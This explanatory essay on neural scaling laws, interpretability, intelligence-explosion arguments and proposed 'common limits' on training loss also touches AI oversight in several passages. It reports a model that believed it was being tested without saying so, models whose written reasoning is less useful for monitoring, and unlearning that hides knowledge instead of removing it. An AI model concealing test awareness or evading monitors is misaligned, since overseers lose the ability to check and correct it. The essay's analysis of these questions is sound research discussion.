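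### A power law from memorising coin tosses

Word frequencies are a natural source of such a power law. According to Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) proves that under certain broad assumptions a law of this kind leads to a scaling law. Zipf's law implies that the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length. This implies a similar power law for the text's unpredictability, which in turn implies one for a model's loss.

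Dębowski illustrates this with an imaginary text about numbered facts, which were each made true or false in advance by a coin toss. Each statement in the text gives a fact's number and whether it is true. The first time a fact comes up, a reader can only guess whether it is true, but they will know the answer every time after that. If the frequencies of the facts follow a power law, the reader's average error also falls as a power law as they read more of the text.

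The chart of loss would show the same straight line for text that has no grammar or logic, where intelligence doesn't help a reader. A power law in loss therefore can't show whether a network is learning to reason or memorising a very long list.

Dębowski also points out that the predicted exponents don't match the measured ones well. The formulas of Michaud and colleagues give exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters when combined with a published estimate of how the unpredictability of text grows. OpenAI measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters.

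The order in which a model learns skills may also depend on more than their frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes an alternative in which a model learns skills one after another, so the number learned grows in proportion to training time. This changes the exponent for training steps from $a/(1+a)$ to $a$. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model could therefore learn a common skill late because that skill depends on a rare one.

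### Predicting the slope from the text

The best quantitative test of the data-based view comes from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, February 2026), which predicted the data exponent from two measurements of the text, with no free parameters.

One measurement is how much extra context helps. A reader who has seen the last 20 tokens can predict the next one better than a reader who has seen only two, but each further token helps less. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its final value as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier tokens. The other is how quickly tokens become unrelated as the distance between them grows. The strongest correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

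The argument connects the two through sampling noise. Estimates of correlations from $D$ tokens have random errors of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so a network can detect a link between tokens $n$ places apart only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than that. The longest usable context is therefore

$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the network quickly learns to use everything within this range, its excess loss is just the uncertainty that remains after $n^*$ tokens of context:

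$$L - E \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

On this account, more data helps mainly by letting a network look further back.

The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each.

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted data exponent | Cut in excess loss from ten times the data |
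|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

The measured exponents agreed with these ranges for all eight points on the WikiText curve and for up to ten of the first twelve on the TinyStories curve. The theory also correctly predicted how the learning curves for different context lengths are related. These curves were far apart when the team first plotted them, but almost coincided after the team rescaled the axes using only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A theory with the wrong mechanism could predict one slope correctly by luck, but would be much less likely to predict the relationship among a whole set of curves.

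The measurements depended partly on neural networks. Almost every long sequence of words occurs only once, so the researchers could not find $\gamma$ by counting and instead estimated it from a trained model's losses at different context lengths. Several kinds of model, including some that were not transformers, gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text rather than of the model. The correlations in WikiText also follow one power law at short distances and another at long ones, and the researchers used only distances below about 32 tokens.

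The theory covers only the case where data are scarce and the network has all the parameters and training it can use. It doesn't predict what extra parameters or compute would do. The networks in these experiments were small and could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences. Models now train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of 100,000 or more. Nobody has tested whether the same mechanism explains how a model learns to use a clue from 200 pages earlier.

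Even if it does, the slope may depend on the network's architecture. The formula assumes that a network learns quickly within its usable context, and the researchers expect shallow networks to fail at this. In artificial languages with a simple nested structure, a different architecture has learned from less data than transformers need. The researchers therefore leave open that an undiscovered architecture could have a steeper slope.

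### Power laws from data without any

If scaling laws come only from power laws in the data, they should disappear when the data have none. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with random walks. They drew a network of 8,192 points joined at random by about 53,000 lines, and generated "text" by starting at a point and repeatedly moving to a random neighbour. The points have similar numbers of neighbours, about 13 on average, and appear about equally often, so the data contain no power law. Small transformers were trained to predict the next point, and their loss still followed a power law in both parameters and data. The best power-law curves had squared errors about 7 times smaller than the best exponential curves for parameters, and about 24 times smaller for data.

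The researchers then made the text gradually more like language. They began with sequences that match real text only in how often one token follows another, then used text generated by very small transformers, and finished with real web pages.

| Training text | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Pairs of tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
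| Written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random walk is a counterexample to the claim that scaling laws require a power law in the data. It is consistent with the weaker claim that the data affect the slope, which the rest of the table supports.

A power law in the amount of data, $D$, is also less surprising than it seems. A program that only counted how often each point follows another would have an excess loss proportional to $1/D$ because of sampling noise. The small exponents of real language still need a special explanation. The power law in parameters is harder to explain, and the researchers suspect that larger networks are just easier to train. They note that a perfect training method, tuned separately for every size, might remove the parameter law. Part of the apparent benefit of size would then come from flaws in how we train small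 networks.

### Crowded directions and fixed slopes

Another explanation starts from the limited space inside a network. A model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is the network's width. In three dimensions, only three directions can be at right angles to one another. A language model may have a few thousand dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, so many directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. When one concept is active, the overlaps make others slightly active too, which causes errors.

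*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives a slope from this crowding. The squared overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition in a simplified network. When the network kept only the most common features, the loss depended on the features' frequencies, as in the skill account. When it represented all the features, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for several quite different patterns of frequency, and the slope changed only when the frequencies were very unequal.

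The team then fitted the losses of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found a width exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The overlaps between token directions also shrank at about the predicted rate. But makers of large models usually add layers as they add width, so a loss that falls as $1/m$ doesn't establish that width caused the fall. The simplified network also has no transformer layers, so it can represent errors in storage but not in processing.

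Liu and Gore account for depth as well as width in their June 2026 argument for fixed exponents. They attribute one part of the excess loss to limited width, and another to limited depth. The first part falls as $1/m$ for width $m$, and the second falls as $1/\ell$ for $\ell$ layers. They think successive layers do similar jobs and average out one another's errors. A transformer's parameter count $N$ is about $12m^2\ell$. If width and depth grow in proportion, $N$ grows as $m^3$, so both parts of the loss fall as $N^{-1/3}$.

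The third part comes from unfinished training. Softmax, the formula that converts a network's outputs into probabilities, gives a weaker correction signal as a prediction approaches certainty. Liu and Gore argue that this makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. When a model reads each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the exponent for data is also one third. When they fitted the exponent to four Pythia models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37.

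The proposal explains some facts that the data-based accounts don't address. With the coefficients fitted to Chinchilla, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers, but any width from 20 to 180 times the number of layers raises the excess loss by less than 5%. This fits OpenAI's finding that a network's shape hardly matters. If new methods change only the coefficients, a company, or a machine doing its research, could reach each level of loss with several times less compute, but each halving of the excess loss would still take 64 times the compute.

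### Which experiments would decide

The accounts disagree most clearly about how fast loss falls with data. Published measurements disagree even more.

| Data exponent for text | Basis |
|---|---|
| 0.14 to 0.19 | Prediction by Cagnetta and colleagues |
| 0.20 | Skill account, as worked out by Dębowski |
| 0.33 | Prediction by Liu and Gore |
| 0.095 | Measured by OpenAI, with no floor |
| 0.28 | Measured for Chinchilla, as published |
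| 0.37 | Measured for Chinchilla, refitted |
| 0.41 and 0.51 | Measured by Barkeshli and colleagues, two training recipes |

These measurements vary so much that almost any theory agrees with at least one of them. Some of the spread comes from whether the formula includes a floor. The last row is more troubling because both figures come from two-layer transformers trained on the same collection of web pages, but with different starting values, learning-rate rules, batch sizes and context lengths. The parameter exponent also changed, from 0.50 to 0.35. If the text or the general nature of transformers fixed the slope, it should not change this much, although the fits are noisy. Lavie and colleagues warn that even the power-law form may partly reflect the restricted formulas that researchers choose to fit.

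Liu and Gore suggest that the data-based and fixed-slope accounts describe different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and the text's statistics set the slope. Later, its predictions become confident, and softmax sets the slope. This would explain why Barkeshli's team saw slopes change with the data. A model trained on a random walk with 13 equally likely next steps can never predict the next step confidently, so it never reaches the stage where the fixed slope should apply. But dividing training into stages also makes the fixed-slope theory harder to test, because its supporters can attribute any result that doesn't fit to the early stage.

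The two slopes can't both continue forever on the same text. Training as long and as well as possible on a body of text can't give a higher loss than a single pass through it. But if the single-pass loss kept falling with an exponent of one third, it would eventually drop below a best-possible loss that falls with an exponent of 0.185, however high it started. So if someone extended the TinyStories experiment to far more data and longer contexts, either the slope Cagnetta's team measured would steepen or the one-third law would break down.

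An easier way to test the two accounts is to train on repeated text. In Cagnetta's account, a model needs new text to detect faint correlations between distant tokens, because rereading the same sample doesn't reduce its sampling noise. In Liu and Gore's account, further training steps on the same text should keep lowering the loss if the text is good and varied enough. An improvement over a few repetitions wouldn't show which account is right, since a network may not learn everything it can from the text on its first pass. But if the loss followed the same curve over dozens of passes as it does with new text, that would be strong evidence against Cagnetta's account.

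A third experiment would train identical networks on artificial languages with different values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, all predictable enough for a model to become confident. The data-based theories predict lines with different slopes, while Liu and Gore predict parallel lines at different heights.

### From a theory of loss to a theory of abilities

Even a theory that passed every test would predict a model's average loss, not its abilities. The skill account comes closest to forecasting abilities. Michaud and colleagues point out that when a model would acquire a skill could be estimated from how often the skill helps to predict the training text. If a network needs 1,000 examples of a skill that helps once in a billion tokens, it must train on a trillion tokens. If the skill helps only once in a trillion tokens, the network needs $10^{15}$ tokens, about 700 times as much text as Chinchilla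 had.

Nobody can make this calculation for an ability that matters. It requires a list of skills, and the closest we have is a rough grouping of 10,000 tokens for a model with 19 million parameters. The number of examples a skill needs is also unknown and probably varies. A skill that combines several familiar ones might need very few, and reinforcement learning can provide practice that was missing from the pretraining text. The theories of loss cover only pretraining, so they leave out that practice and the gains from longer answers.

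Splitting the average loss into parts may help. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports that researchers who separated a language model's loss by groups of similar examples found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. This can reveal an ability as it appears, but a forecaster would need to know in advance which group to watch. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that two models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might also differ in how well they reason or how much they gain from reinforcement learning.

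## What it means to build capable systems without understanding them

People use "understanding why scaling works" to mean several different things, and a company can have one of them without the others. Suppose it plans to train a model with a hundred times the compute of its last one. Before training, its engineers may be able to predict the model's loss, or what the model will be able to do. They may also be able to explain why loss falls along a power law, and therefore what would make it fall faster. Once the model exists, they may be able to explain how it works, such as the steps it takes to multiply two numbers.

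Companies are best at predicting loss, as long as they stick to one recipe. The record is poor when the recipe changes. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the older rate, going from a loss of 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years, but OpenAI had a model with a loss of 0.76 before the end of November. OpenAI's engineers may have expected the faster drop, since they knew which methods they were about to use.

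Researchers can only partly explain the power law, and rival theories still differ on what sets its slope. Forecasts of what models will be able to do are even weaker. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear as loss falls further, and that developers may not be testing for them yet.

### Looking inside a trained model

The developers of a model can inspect all of its parameters, but these are just unlabeled numbers. Interpretability is the field that studies this problem. On the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, the team writes of models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

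For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed for a complete account of a network's meaningful components and how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. One obstacle to a complete account, according to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), is that a single behaviour can come from several mechanisms at once, spread over many parts of the network. The two changes suggest that nobody is close to a complete account, although Lindsey's reasons are mostly about how urgent safety work has become.

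Another obstacle is the amount of material to interpret. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the network's activity at each token as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Some features have a clear meaning, such as distress or awareness of being tested, but many only track grammar. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations.

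Researchers working with the team therefore tried averaging the activity over a whole reply before extracting features. In one example, a small open model had to name the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features from the usual method concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged method concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an investigator wants to know. But averaging loses detail. A judge model could pick out the right reply from ten candidates 95% of the time with the usual features, but only 74% with the averaged ones.

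*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe a snapshot of that activity in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt snapshot matches the original, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't state this in its output. In a separate exercise, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misbehave.

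However, the training doesn't force the descriptions to be true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that only looks like an explanation, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. Even a true description of what a model is representing doesn't explain how the model computed it.

Simpler tools also help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons of open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Nobody could have learned this just by asking the models questions and marking the answers.

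Newer models are harder to follow from the outside. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read a model's internal activity could make up for this. According to 新浪网, they can already catch problems that a reader of the model's output would miss, but Anthropic doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

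As of late 2026, interpretability research can often identify what a model is representing, and sometimes which parts of it are involved in a particular behaviour. It can't explain how a large model produces most of its behaviour, or certify that a dangerous ability is absent.

### Results without insight

Companies have built very capable models without understanding them, which suggests that people don't need to understand intelligence to produce it. Evolution is a precedent, since random variation and selection produced the human brain without anyone understanding how intelligence works.

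Selective breeding is a closer comparison, because people choose the goal. Farmers turned a wild grass into maize over thousands of years without knowing that genes exist. In 1896, a few years before biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, breeders at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for its oil content. Each year they only had to measure the oil and plant seed from the oiliest ears. After about a century, the oil content had risen from under 5% to around 20%, far higher than in any of the original plants.

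Pachocki similarly thinks that the techniques used in AI development mostly harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of text. From a distance, he writes, AI development may look like ordinary software, with a different technique for each ability. In training, engineers choose the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the parameters, but no one writes down the methods the model ends up using.

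Engineers can train a model without understanding how it works, but they still need to know a great deal about training, just as a breeder who knows nothing about genes still needs to know a great deal about growing maize. When Google trained its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, the loss suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions, and the engineers found a fix without fully understanding the cause. Each time, they went back to a copy of the model saved roughly 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text, and the jump didn't recur. Bad text alone didn't seem to be the cause, because the loss didn't jump when they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy.

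Much of the skill in training large models seems to be of this kind. A badly chosen learning-rate schedule misled the field about model size, and more precise arithmetic in one layer raised the highest performance a reinforcement-learning run could reach. The claim that nobody needs to understand is right about the inner workings of the trained model but wrong about the training process. Evolution could do without understanding because it had hundreds of millions of years and no budget to keep to, but a company that wastes a large training run has to pay for another.

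### A machine that inherits its makers' ignorance

In Good's argument, people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design something better than itself. A possible objection is that people designed today's models only in the sense that breeders designed the greyhound.

1. People build a machine that is as good as they are at AI research, by scaling up a method whose results they can't explain.
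2. The machine learned AI research from what people had written and done, so it starts out with their methods and their ignorance.
3. Their most dependable method is to train something bigger.
4. The machine will therefore try to improve on itself by training something bigger, and this will cost as much as it would have cost people.

If that is right, then replacing human researchers with machines changes little, and progress continues at whatever pace factories can supply chips.

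The second step is more plausible than it may sound, because being intelligent doesn't tell anyone how intelligence works. Everyone has a human brain, but no one can design a better one. Anthropic's researchers have found evidence that language models can notice some of their own internal states, but that is far from understanding how their intelligence works.

The objection is strongest against a machine that only equals its makers, but even such a machine could improve designs by trial and error. For example, Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was in use for more than a century before anyone had a proper theory of heat engines. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small test engine, varied one part at a time, and nearly doubled the work such engines did per bushel of coal. James Watt then roughly doubled it again, after working out that the engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder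 it had just cooled. Watt had no general theory either, but he knew what to change because he had diagnosed the fault.

An example with invented numbers shows the value of that kind of insight. Suppose one idea in 50 improves the efficiency of training, and each success improves it by 2%. Doubling efficiency then takes 35 successes, or 1,750 experiments. A machine running in thousands of copies could come up with the ideas in an afternoon, but it would still need chips to test them. If a better understanding of training raised the success rate to one idea in five, 175 experiments would be enough. In this example, progress is possible without understanding, but understanding saves nine-tenths of the experiments. It would save even more compute if the experiments had to be large. Some do, because certain reinforcement-learning methods that lead in short runs fall behind in long ones.

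A more capable machine researcher might also find the missing theory. OpenAI's models already produce groundbreaking mathematics, and a theory of neural networks would be partly mathematical. Machine researchers would also have advantages over people who study brains, because they could copy the network they were studying, change one thing and rerun it as often as they liked. Anthropic's AI research agents have made some early progress in locating the parts of a model linked to unwanted behaviour, 新浪网 reports.

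This reply is more speculative than the one about trial and error. A computer can check a proof, but a theory of why networks become capable has to be tested by experiments, and some of those may need large models. There may also be no short theory. If a model's ability consists of an enormous number of separate skills, as in one account of scaling laws, a full explanation might be about as long as the list of skills. A clever machine would then understand little more than its makers do and would have to keep experimenting.

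The inherited-ignorance argument is therefore a serious objection to the word "unquestionably" in Good's paper. It shows that an explosion needn't begin as soon as a machine matches the people who built it. Whether one begins later depends on how quickly experiments produce useful results and how many of them the available chips can run. The argument doesn't settle either question.

A poor understanding of AI systems is a bigger obstacle to controlling them than to making them more capable. A company can make a model more capable using loss forecasts and practical skill, but to know whether the model is safe, it also needs to know what the model can do and, ideally, how. Capability can therefore advance faster than oversight even without an intelligence explosion.

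### Stopping at an agreed loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits" on training. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He hopes that one limit would lead to a series of them. He expects that as loss falls, current auditing methods will get worse and models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

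A company can forecast loss before a training run, so with a limit on loss it can tell that it is about to cross the limit before it has a finished model to test. It can also forecast compute, but better methods let a company do more with the same compute, which is why Tenobrus of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks loss is a much better basis for a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They analysed a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months, and concluded that it would be good but not as good as other ways to slow down.

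The proposal is somewhat urgent. Pachocki expects the next important abilities to appear at a loss of 0.70. At the pace of 2026, OpenAI would reach that loss in less than the 6 to 18 months in which Lindsey's team hopes its medium-term research will produce results.

One difficulty is that companies' losses aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.8, its loss per token is 0.9 when the word is two tokens and 0.6 when it is three, although the prediction is no better. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. The difference in tokens is, but the difference in test text is harder to correct because each company measures loss on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, reports that only the slopes of the companies' curves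 are comparable for now.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's models are a bigger problem for the proposal, because a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 (loss about 0.876, score 137) but allowed the stronger o3 (loss about 0.902, score 149). If Ivanov's estimate for open models holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would shift their effort to methods the limit doesn't cover. Kaplan thinks this shift could be dangerous, since reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

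He also warns that a company could change the number through its choice of training setup or test format. An overconfident model can even have a higher loss than a less accurate one, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses when this happens. On a test of yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.97 has a loss of 0.55, because its rare mistakes add so much to its loss. A rule against models with a loss below 0.52 would allow only the more accurate one. Overconfidence might be easy to correct afterwards, so a company could stay above the limit by waiting until after the measurement to correct it.

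A limit on trained models also doesn't stop research into better training. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects companies to keep accumulating better methods while they wait, which could make progress abrupt once someone exceeds the limit. He would rather cap compute or delay the deployment of new models. Lorica finds the same concern in Anthropic's reply. Davidmanheim goes further than any of them and would begin by stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules.

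Anthropic's leaders oppose halting AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead wants laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Kaplan proposes jointly tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would cover much of what loss misses, but they are harder to turn into a single limit that everyone promises not to exceed.

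The hardest part of any such agreement may be deciding when to resume. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's suggested milestone, a better way to monitor models, illustrates the problem. Researchers can test a new monitor by counting the hidden faults it catches in models they have sabotaged themselves, but they can't know how many it misses in a model whose workings they don't understand.

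## How much progress comes from scale and how much from better methods and data

A cap on training compute would slow AI progress a lot if most of that progress came from bigger training runs, and much less if it came from better methods and data. Bigger runs can't explain all of the progress. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$, at most five times as much. With the same design, five times the compute would have cut the loss by about 8% under OpenAI's scaling law, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's capability index, while the Claude Fable models released between June and November 2026 score from 170 to 179 on Anthropic's version of it.

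机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He considers it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without ever using more than $10^{26}$ operations in a single run. That would be a problem for regulators, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use $10^{26}$ operations to define a frontier model. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June 2026. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

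### Measuring better methods in units of compute

Researchers usually measure a better method by the compute it saves. If an old method needs $10^{22}$ operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs $10^{21}$, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. More generally, the compute-equivalent gain $f(C)$ is the number that satisfies

$$L_{\text{new}}\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = L_{\text{old}}(C)$$

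where $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the losses that the two methods reach with a given amount of compute. "Method" here covers the architecture, the training procedure and the choice of data.

To estimate the gain from historical records, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) collected published results for hundreds of language models and fitted a formula that separated the effect of compute from the effect of the date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding as an increase in pretraining efficiency of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83 times a year. But newer models had both better methods and more compute, so gains from one can easily be misattributed to the other in a statistical fit. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might shrink the estimate by about a factor of ten.

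The other way is to fix a target and track how much less compute or time it takes to reach. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. For language, Cunningham and colleagues found that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because that figure measures time rather than operations, it may include gains from using chips more fully. It also covers only one rather easy target.

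These estimates are all for pretraining. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth another tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the longer answers take more compute to produce. Later estimates of efficiency gains across the whole process, from pretraining to the finished model, run up to about tenfold a year. They are typically based on how much less compute a newer model needed to match an older model's benchmark scores, and they could be too high for several reasons. Developers may have tuned the newer model to those benchmarks, or the questions may have leaked into its training text. A small model can also learn from the output of a large one, whose training compute isn't counted in the small model's total. And matching an existing level of performance may be easier than reaching a new one, so efficiency at the frontier may be rising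 more slowly.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach's team at MIT tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from the older LSTM architecture, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for data, tokenizers and one further design change brought the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

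The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Most of the missing gain seemed to come from the transformer's advantage growing with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer was invented, gave a ratio of about 77.

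The scaling formulas show how this can happen. Suppose the old method's excess loss is $k_1C^{-a_1}$ and the new one's is $k_2C^{-a_2}$. Setting the losses equal, as in the definition above, gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/a_2} C^{\,1-a_1/a_2}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, its line on a log-log chart is steeper, and the fraction saved grows with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues call this a scale-dependent improvement. Baidu's 2017 experiments found no design that made the line steeper, so the replacement of the LSTM may have been a rare event. When the MIT team compared a current transformer with one built from early parts, the two lines had nearly the same slope.

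Dividing a compute budget better between parameters and data is another scale-dependent improvement, although it doesn't change an exponent. OpenAI's 2020 rule and DeepMind's 2022 rule lead to similar models at small budgets but increasingly different ones as budgets grow, so following OpenAI's rule did little harm at first and more later.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
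| OpenAI's split of the budget to DeepMind's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The total corresponds to an improvement of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. The remaining gap between this estimate and the 22,000-fold one is only a factor of 6.5. But for someone training with just $10^{16}$ operations, methods improved only about 20-fold in the same period, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in a decade.

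The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extended the trend lines from there to budgets of about $10^{22}$ operations, so a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the gain. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers but have hardly tried with large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the extrapolation implies. The finding that the gap widens with scale is easier to believe, since it widened within the measured range.

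When an improvement helps more at larger scale, it is hard to say what share of progress comes from scale. Suppose a new design is equivalent to having 10 times as much compute at a developer's current compute budget, and 80 times as much at a budget 1,000 times larger. A developer who adopts both the design and the larger budget ends up with the equivalent of 80,000 times the original compute. If the developer increases the budget first, scale contributes a factor of 1,000 and the design a factor of 80. If the developer switches designs first, the design contributes a factor of 10 and scale a factor of 8,000. Measured in factors of ten, the design's share is 39% in the first case and 20% in the second, although the result is the same. The extra factor of eight requires both changes, so any rule for dividing it between them is arbitrary.

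The measured rate of progress can also depend on which older model researchers use for comparison. The MIT team imagines a developer who trains a transformer with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters process each token. The developer uses about four times as much compute each year but invents nothing after the first year. Efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Efficiency can therefore appear to grow exponentially against an old baseline for years without improving on the models that companies use now.

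A method that helps only at scale is also easy to miss, because it might look useless or even harmful in a small experiment, and a researcher with few chips would drop it. A shortage of compute can therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, which matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

### Crossing each year's methods with each year's data

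Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text dataset and a published model recipe, which fixed the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

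They then trained combinations of recipes and text collections from different years, with budgets of up to $10^{19}$ operations. Training an old recipe on new text showed how much the data contributed, and training a new recipe on old text did the same for model design. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. They also repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce noise.

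At $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement worked almost independently, since adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger than the gain from models. Because the gains multiply, counting doublings is more informative. Data contributed 3.6 doublings and models contributed 1.9, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the total.

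This seems to contradict the MIT study, which credits a change of architecture with most of the progress. But Patel and Han began in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment leaves out the largest architectural change. Their benchmarks may also favour newer data. Some recent collections use a filter trained to keep text that improves a model's performance, and such text could help more with exam-style questions than with other tasks.

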